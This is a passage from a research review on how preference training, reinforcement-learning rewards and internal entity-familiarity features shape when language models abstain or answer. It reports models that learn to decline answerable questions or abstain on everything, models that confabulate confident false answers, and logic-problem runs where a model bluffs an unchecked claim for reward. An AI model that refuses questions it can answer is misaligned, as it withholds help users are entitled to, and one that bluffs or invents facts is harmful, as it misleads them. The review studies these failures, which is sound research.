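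Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, measured abstention in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. One version was trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training focused on the "unknown" option in a test of social bias, where "unknown" is correct when the text gives no basis for choosing a person. Rath then gave the model ordinary questions with an extra choice, "Cannot be determined", that was never correct.

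| Version of the model | ARC-Challenge (science) | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.1% | 13.0% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary responses | 6.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| After preference training | 86.5% | 67.8% | 34.1% |

The table shows how often each version abstained. Adding the option to abstain cut the preference-trained model's accuracy on the science questions by 49 points, so it abstained on many questions it could otherwise answer. It had learned to take the option whenever a question offered one, rather than to recognise when it lacked an answer.

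Rath's result shows that preference training can greatly increase abstention, at least in a small model choosing from a fixed list. It does not show how ordinary raters' preferences affect abstention, and the fine-tuned comparison model differed in both training method and data. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs, reversing only the raters' choices between an abstention and a guess for one copy, then count each copy's abstentions on answerable and unanswerable questions.

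## What reinforcement learning does to abstention

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, researchers write the rule that sets the reward, so they can train two copies of one model under different rules and compare how often each abstains. Any difference comes from the rule or from chance, since runs that differ only in their random seed can end differently. Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

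### How a reward changes the rate of abstention

Many of the studies use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, often eight, and a program scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

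Suppose eight responses to a solvable problem consist of two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The table compares a reward given only for correct answers with one that also deducts a point for each error.

| Response | Number | Score, correct answers only | Advantage | Score, penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
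| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

When only correct answers earn points, training discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. With the penalty for wrong answers, abstaining becomes more likely, because the model answers this problem correctly only a third of the time.

If all eight responses to a question get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore can't reinforce abstention in a model that never abstains, even where abstaining would score higher. The same problem keeps a model that always abstains from learning to answer once its answers have become good enough.

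GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the contribution of each response as

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the advantage, and r is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. If ε is 0.2, a good response earns no further credit once it is 20% more likely than before. A separate term penalises the model for drifting away from a fixed reference copy. The standard algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, leave out this division, and calculate that including it would move the point at which one kind of response starts to earn more reward than another.

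An update on one question affects others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect on logic problems in which a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on problems where the conclusion followed moved the verdict on problems where it didn't about as much as an update on those problems themselves, with a ratio of 1.03. Rewards on solvable problems could therefore make a model less likely to abstain on unsolvable ones, even if it never trained on any.

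### Rewards for correct answers only

Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention at each stage of training for Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after every stage. The table shows recall (the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained) and accuracy on answerable questions. Both are averages over the datasets in AbstentionBench.

| Stage | Recall, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
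|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards, here for mathematics and checkable instructions, makes abstention worse. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop is only one or two points and the language model that classified the responses was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. The gains from preference training are much larger, at ten points, and count against the view that preference training always discourages abstention. Some of the gain may be added caveats, which AbstentionBench accepts as abstentions.

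Although the averages don't show it, the 8B model's recall fell below the pretrained model's on questions whose context omits a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs prednisone. The drop was sharpest during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few questions of this kind, which would mean that the loss came from a lack of examples rather than from a reward.

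Two models trained to reason at length abstained far less than the models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B had a recall of 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. Both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals on answerable questions. However, their developers trained them to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, without a reward, so the average drop of 24 points is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning to train o1, which had a recall of 66%, close to that of several models without extended reasoning, but there was no earlier version of o1 to compare it with.

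More reasoning did not help s1.1 abstain either. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off its reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced a final answer. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and fell on another. Changing o1's effort setting had mixed results.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) test this more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and compared each model before and after. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but a correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. They call the resulting loss of abstention the hallucination tax.

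They report in their summary that abstention rates could fall by more than 80%. That fall is relative, and the models' average abstention rates on unanswerable questions were no higher than about 20% before training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, a relative fall of 73%. The other three models abstained on at most 1% of those problems after training.

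To reverse the effect, Shi and colleagues included unanswerable problems in training, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering solvable ones. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The problem asks for the erased number, which is 7. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, so many answers fit. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. When the same model was trained with some unanswerable problems, it said that there wasn't enough information to determine the answer and that it didn't know.

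The model earned the point on an altered problem only if it abstained. Each cell below gives the result of training on solvable problems alone, then the result of training with 10% of them replaced by altered ones.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable word problems | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
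| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The altered problems raised the three larger models' abstention rates above their starting levels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 30% on the word problems and ended at 85%. These models also kept most of their accuracy on school mathematics, so they had learned to distinguish solvable problems from unanswerable ones. The smallest model abstained often only when altered problems made up at least 30% of the training set.

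The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because the test contained only unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but a model that declined every factual question would score 100%.

They also didn't report how often the models abstained on solvable problems, so some of the accuracy lost on the competition problems may be due to false abstention. The training data may have encouraged it. When two of the researchers checked a sample of altered problems, they judged only 87% of o3-mini's changes correct. Some of the rest may still have been solvable, and the model would have been rewarded for abstaining on them.

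### The break-even penalty

Training on altered problems teaches a model to notice faults in a question. The reward has to penalise errors to teach the model to abstain on a sound question that it probably can't solve. Under the scoring rule discussed earlier, an error penalty of λ makes abstaining the better choice when the chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). For a model that is right with probability p, answering and abstaining therefore have the same expected score when λ = p/(1 − p).

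Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with penalties above and below the break-even point. The reward was 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong or unreadable answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so its break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

If a group of n responses contains k abstentions, the expected advantage of an answer is

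(k/n) × (p − (1 − p)λ)

and that of an abstention has the opposite sign. The second bracket is the expected score for answering. If it is negative, every group that contains both kinds of response makes abstaining more likely. If p never changed, any penalty above 2.34 should therefore end with a model that always abstains. The table shows how often the model answered 500 new problems after 100 training steps. It had answered 98% of them before training.

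| Penalty, relative to break-even | Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering initially lost about 0.18 points on average, so training favoured abstention. But the model was also getting better at mathematics, and within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the 75% needed for answering to gain points on average. From then on, training favoured answering. At four times the break-even penalty, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the required 90%. Answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80, so the model could no longer learn that answering might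 gain points.

Accuracy on answered problems can also rise because a model skips the hard ones. But most of the rise was probably real improvement, because accuracy also rose in the two runs with the smallest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. It went from 71% to 79% in one run and from 73% to 79% in the other.

The evidence for this account is stronger in the logic problems, because only one run used the penalty of 1.25 times break-even. In the logic problems, the safe option was to claim without proof that the conclusion followed, and this claim was rewarded without being checked. Bottman and Oblomkov compared rewards for valid work with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but did not give more as the model improved. They ran nine matched pairs in which the safe option initially earned more. By the end of all nine lottery runs, the model chose the safe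 option almost every time. In five of the nine runs that rewarded valid work, it either never settled on the safe option or later moved away from it.

In the abstention runs, the paper's "honesty" score measures coverage rather than honesty. It is the share of problems that the model answers, so a model that answers 94% of them scores 94% and one that always abstains scores 0%. The name suits the logic problems, where the safe option is a bluff, but in the abstention runs the safe option is "I don't know". The score falls when a model falsely claims ignorance about a problem it can solve, but it also falls when a model rightly abstains on a problem it would have got wrong.

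The reward did little to make the model judge each problem separately. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. With penalties below break-even, it answered most of the problems on which its success rate was too low for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. At four times break-even, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts. The model behaved almost as if one threshold had moved for all problems at once, as one would expect if an update on one problem affects the others about equally.

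Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with generous terms and tightening them once the model has improved. On the harder logic problems, a model trained this way gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. Under the same terms, a copy trained without the generous phase fell to between 4% and 15%. For abstention, this approach would mean starting with a low penalty and raising it later, but they did not test that.

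### What each avoided error costs

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the same reward, which they call Reinforced Hesitation, with a wider range of penalties. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, so here the model did learn to abstain more often when puzzles were harder.

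With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300, while it stayed above 95% on the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov's account also fits, because the model's accuracy on the easier puzzles improved before it could stop answering them entirely at a penalty of 10, but not at 20.

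The method also worked with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harder problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The figures for correct answers and abstentions are partly calculated from the other figures.

| Penalty during training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed about five errors per 100 problems and lost one correct answer, so this model abstained mostly on problems it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but lost about 25 more correct answers. If an error really takes away 10 points, the higher penalty is still worthwhile, because it saves 35 points and loses 25. But about three quarters of the abstentions in the last row would be false, assuming that the model could still solve the problems solved by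 the copy trained without a penalty.

The repeated attempts at the puzzles, described earlier, also reveal false abstention. They cut the abstention rate of the model trained with a penalty of 1 from 19.5% to 0.5%, and about 15 of those 19 percentage points became correct answers, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had declined.

On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with training a model to state its confidence accurately and then applying a threshold to that confidence. The two methods scored about the same when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized.

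Each of these models has its own fixed tendency to abstain. To get one adjustable model, the researchers varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt. This model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varied penalties, did slightly better overall.

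### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

Liang and colleagues wanted a model that says what information it lacks when it abstains. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of roughly 70% solvable problems and 30% of the altered problems from Shi and colleagues.

| Response | Solvable problem | Unanswerable problem |
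|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| Abstention without it | −1 | 0.3 |

On a solvable problem, a wrong answer scores higher than an abstention. Training with this reward therefore improves the model's recognition of faulty questions but also encourages guessing on sound ones it can't solve. Suppose the model assigns probability u to a question being faulty and would answer a sound version correctly with probability p. Answering scores (1 − u)p on average, and abstaining with the right explanation scores u − (1 − u). If p is 0.5, abstaining is better only when u is above 60%. Without the deduction for abstaining on solvable problems, the threshold would be 33%.

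The results for several versions of the model show the effect of that deduction, along with the contribution of each stage of training.

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
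| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Full training, no deduction | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The original model abstained on answerable questions twice as often as on unanswerable ones. Full training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 59 points and on answerable ones by less than 2, which a change in the threshold for abstaining couldn't do alone. But five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, achieved most of that improvement without training, raising abstention on unanswerable questions to 59.2%. The original model must already have had much of the information it needed to recognise such questions, but didn't use it to abstain.

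Training with unanswerable questions raised accuracy on answerable ones from 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues say it preserved performance. The version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%. Compared with that version, which is a fairer baseline, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points.

The largest gains came on a test drawn from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples. On two tests from other collections, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other.

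The share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and explained the problem correctly rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Without supervised fine-tuning first, that share reached only 8.5%, although the model still abstained on 65.1% of those questions. A reward can strengthen a good explanation only if the model happens to write one. Jha and colleagues seem to have met a similar obstacle in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a ternary-reward study from January 2026. They varied the reward for abstaining and the supervised training before it, and reported that limited exploration held back learning on open-ended tasks.

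### A better signal or a different threshold

Training that changes how often a model abstains can leave its internal signal of whether a conclusion follows almost intact. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to a model's hidden states before its reinforcement learning on the logic problems. The probe was meant to separate conclusions that followed from those that didn't. They then applied it to ten copies that had learned to claim that nearly every conclusion followed. It still separated the two kinds of problem, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the scores had shifted so far that, with its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the conclusions that didn't follow as ones that did.

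*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested whether reinforcement learning does better than filtering an untrained model's answers. Qwen3-14B was trained on TriviaQA questions with a confidence threshold t stated in the prompt. The reward followed the rescaled rule described earlier, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error. Training used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the main tests used 65% and 85%.

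The filter, like Moon's outside program, compared t with a probability derived from the original model's assessment of its own answer. A third method replaced this self-assessment with a selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 answers to predict which were right. The table averages the results over both test thresholds.

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
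|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Original model with trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 |

For every 100 questions, the original model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones. After training with the best variant of reinforcement learning, it gave about 22 right and 6 wrong. The training removed most of the errors but also about half of the correct answers, and the resulting error rate was close to the filter's. A well-placed threshold on a signal the model already had could therefore have provided most of the benefit.

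The trained selector was better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the original model's self-assessment, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. As a result, it let through more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong.

The comparison does not support general conclusions about reinforcement learning, because each run used only 504 questions and the differences between the four variants changed direction from one random seed to another. Penalising errors had a clear effect in an earlier phase of the same project, where three models trained with the penalty scored 0.13 to 0.34 points more per TriviaQA question than versions trained with a reward for correct answers only.

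Training also did not make the model follow the stated threshold closely. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 points. In a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold and always used 75%, the reduction was 2.2 points. The way GRPO compares responses offers a partial explanation. If every response in a group is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The model gets information about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

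On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector's average score beat the filter's by about as much as on TriviaQA. The selector also ranked answers better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But its scores were converted into probabilities using a mapping from TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers it let through were wrong by the automatic grading. All the methods scored below zero on NQ-Open, so never answering would have earned more points.

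## Recognising a name and the default to decline

Bottman and Oblomkov's probe could still separate the two kinds of logic problem after reinforcement learning had changed what the model wrote. Interpretability researchers want to know what such a signal consists of and how it affects the response. Their best-known explanation covers questions about named people, places and works. On this account, a chat model declines to answer by default, and an internal signal that the name is familiar turns that default off. If the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact, it invents an answer.

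### Features for known and unknown names

A single number in a hidden state rarely has one clear meaning, because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the use of many features, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one piece of text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder with Qwen3-1.7B that describes each state of 2,048 numbers with 50 of its 32,768 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text on which it is active, and they can use its direction to steer the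 model.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders to look for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They dropped names in between.

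Each feature's score was the difference between how often it was active on the last token of known names and how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. A feature active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.75. The features were then ranked by their lowest score across the four types of name, which ruled out features that worked only for basketball players.

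The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the top unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men". In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the test on 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had held back. The two features separated known from unknown names with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, so both are informative, but neither is a reliable detector by itself.

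### Steering with the features

Ferrando and colleagues next asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain on nearly all of them, while adding the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly. Abstention fell much further when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction.

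In individual examples, raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, and raising the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The features also changed how the model retrieved facts. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. In Gemma 2, early heads gather a name into its last token, and later heads fetch facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These later heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. A steered model may therefore decline to discuss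 a famous player partly because the facts never reached the end of the prompt.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had no chat training. Google later taught the model to abstain on unknown names, using fine-tuning data that encouraged refusals in order to reduce false answers. Because features from the base model control this later behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a way of recognising names that the model had learned in pretraining. That could explain how a limited set of fine-tuning examples teaches a model to abstain on names that the examples never mention, since fine-tuning would only have to connect an existing signal to a new response.

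### One question through the circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features of this kind affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper, replaces parts of the network with features that approximate them, 30 million in Haiku's case, and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on one prompt. Because the graph describes the approximation, the researchers check it by changing the same features in the original model.

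One prompt was "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. In the graph, sports-related features promote naming a sport, but the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active when an assistant disputes a premise or reports that it lacks information. Every user question has this format, so declining is the default. The pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the push to decline. Nothing in the prompt counteracts that push, and the response opens with "I apologize".

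When the researchers removed the chat format and had the model continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The model therefore declines by default only when it is acting as an assistant, as one would expect if chat training added that default.

When the question names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". The table uses invented strengths to show how such a circuit adds up in a model that declines when the total is above 2. The responses in the table are those Lindsey and colleagues report.

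| Question | Chat format | Unfamiliar name | Recognition | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | +3 | +2 | 0 | 5 | Declined |
| Michael Jordan's sport | +3 | 0 | −6 | −3 | "Basketball" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | +3 | +2 | 0 | 5 | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | +3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Named a paper he didn't write |

The last row shows the misfire. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Haiku credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active here too, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined. In the table, this would remove the −2 and restore the +2, for a total of 5.

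The strength of the default to decline sets the threshold, and familiarity with the name serves as the confidence signal. The signal failed for Karpathy because recognising his name is different from knowing the title of one of his papers. This may also help explain why models invent references attributed to well-known authors, a case that the bound by Kalai and colleagues does not cover.

### How far the interventions support the circuit

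Most of the other interventions on Haiku also had the expected effect. Raising the "known" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline. This doesn't necessarily contradict the circuit, because adding 2 to Jordan's total in the table would still leave it at −1. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which is a more serious difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

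Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why attention to a name changes, which was one of the main effects Ferrando and colleagues found. The Haiku study is good evidence that a circuit of this kind operates on a few chosen prompts, but it doesn't measure how often the circuit determines whether Haiku abstains.

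### Normal values have little effect

Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, adding vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. Che and Li reproduced the effect. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised Gemma's abstention rate from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only on the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

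Che and Li also matched questions about known names with questions about unknown ones and copied values between them. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names, and Llama 3.1 8B 44.8 points more often. If a feature accounted for this gap, copying its value from an unknown name to a known one should reproduce the gap, and copying in the other direction should remove it. They tested both of the original features and a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names.

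| What they copied | Model | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four figures for the single features differs significantly from zero. The average difference had much larger effects, which suggests that familiarity does influence abstention but that the information is spread over many features. The low removal figures may understate familiarity's role, since Che and Li changed only one layer and one token. When they removed a direction for safety refusals in the same limited way, refusals fell by 5 or 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere. Ferrando and colleagues altered weights throughout the model, which could be why they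 saw such a large effect.

Another experiment compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Models' accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

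Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a feature that detects invented names without controlling abstention. In Gemma 2 2B, it was active on 88% of invented names and on no real ones, yet amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined. The feature's position helps reconcile this with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who steered an unknown-entity feature in layer 15. This one is in layer 22, too late to affect two of the main heads that fetch facts, which are in layers 18 and 20.

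Galeone and colleagues also tried the average difference between invented and real names, which separated the two groups perfectly. Adding it made the model invent more answers instead of fewer. Che and Li cite another negative result from Vicentino's (2026) replication in a Qwen model, where steering a single feature did not improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

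### Models that recognise names and answer anyway

Familiarity affects how often at least one newer model abstains. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction at a single layer. Steering toward lower familiarity raised the model's abstention rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering toward higher familiarity cut the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero.

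Familiarity was also linked to declining without steering. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known Polish athletes, mostly those with a weaker familiarity signal (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the signal hardly predicted which questions the model would decline. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the difference between famous and unknown names, but leave other differences unexplained.

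Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the 12 models in that study that declined on its own, although models from all four families distinguished real names from invented ones. A companion study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, whose internal states separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The models still declined only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of which were about people who were obscure or didn't exist.

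These models also recognised far more names than they could describe. Even under a lenient standard, the smallest accurately described only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest described 33. The Karpathy error is an example of the same gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about the person. But raising the standard for recognition would not help by itself in Bielik, because the models almost never abstain even when the familiarity signal is low.

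*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar division among models asked about people's names. One group often answered "unknown", while another always produced a confident biography.

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default, answering unless something triggers an abstention. The model declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It answered all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, and got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei also found features associated with abstaining, including one for the opening word "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff"), but none that marked wrong answers in general. The autoencoder used to find these features captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so it could have missed such a feature.

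Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so Kazei groups it with Gemma and Claude. This is weaker evidence than the graphs for Haiku, because a model that answers by default but abstains whenever a question mentions a recent date would behave the same way. Finding features that inhibit a default to decline would be more direct evidence.

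Kazei suggests that later training determines the default. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, while Qwen3's technical report describes no comparable step. This fits the results for Bielik, where the models recognised names but almost never declined. However, the comparison is between finished models that differ in many other ways.

### Questions without a name to recognise

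A familiarity signal for names can't explain every abstention. The owner who asks for a prednisone dose without giving the dog's weight has named a familiar drug but left out a necessary number. Similarly, Minecraft is a familiar game, but a model still has to detect that the supplied pages don't mention copper horse armor. If familiarity with the subject weakens the default to decline, it could make an unsupported answer more likely in such cases.

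The "can't answer" features may still play a part, since they are also active when an assistant disputes a premise or reports that it lacks information. But Lindsey and colleagues traced what activates them only for questions about names. Nguyen and colleagues' commit-abstain circuit instead describes the decision as a competition between committing to an answer and abstaining.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes one example that involves no named person or work. When told to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied "I don't know!" Without the role, it correctly answered 3√3. In the graph, features for a child speaking raised the activity of "I don't know" features, so the role moved the model towards abstaining without removing its knowledge of the answer.

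A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also made Haiku more likely to decline when the prompt cast it as a preschooler. The same feature was active when the prompt cast Haiku as a graduate student, but the model then answered correctly, so difficulty alone didn't make it decline. The feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which Haiku answered even as a preschooler. Increasing the feature's activation on that question made Haiku more likely to decline in the preschooler role. Anthropic presents these as preliminary findings from a single attribution graph.

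## Where in the network the decision forms

Familiarity with a name can't explain every abstention, so researchers have looked in the hidden states for a more general signal that a question is unanswerable, and for the parts of the network that turn such a signal into the first word of a response.

### Reading answerability from hidden states

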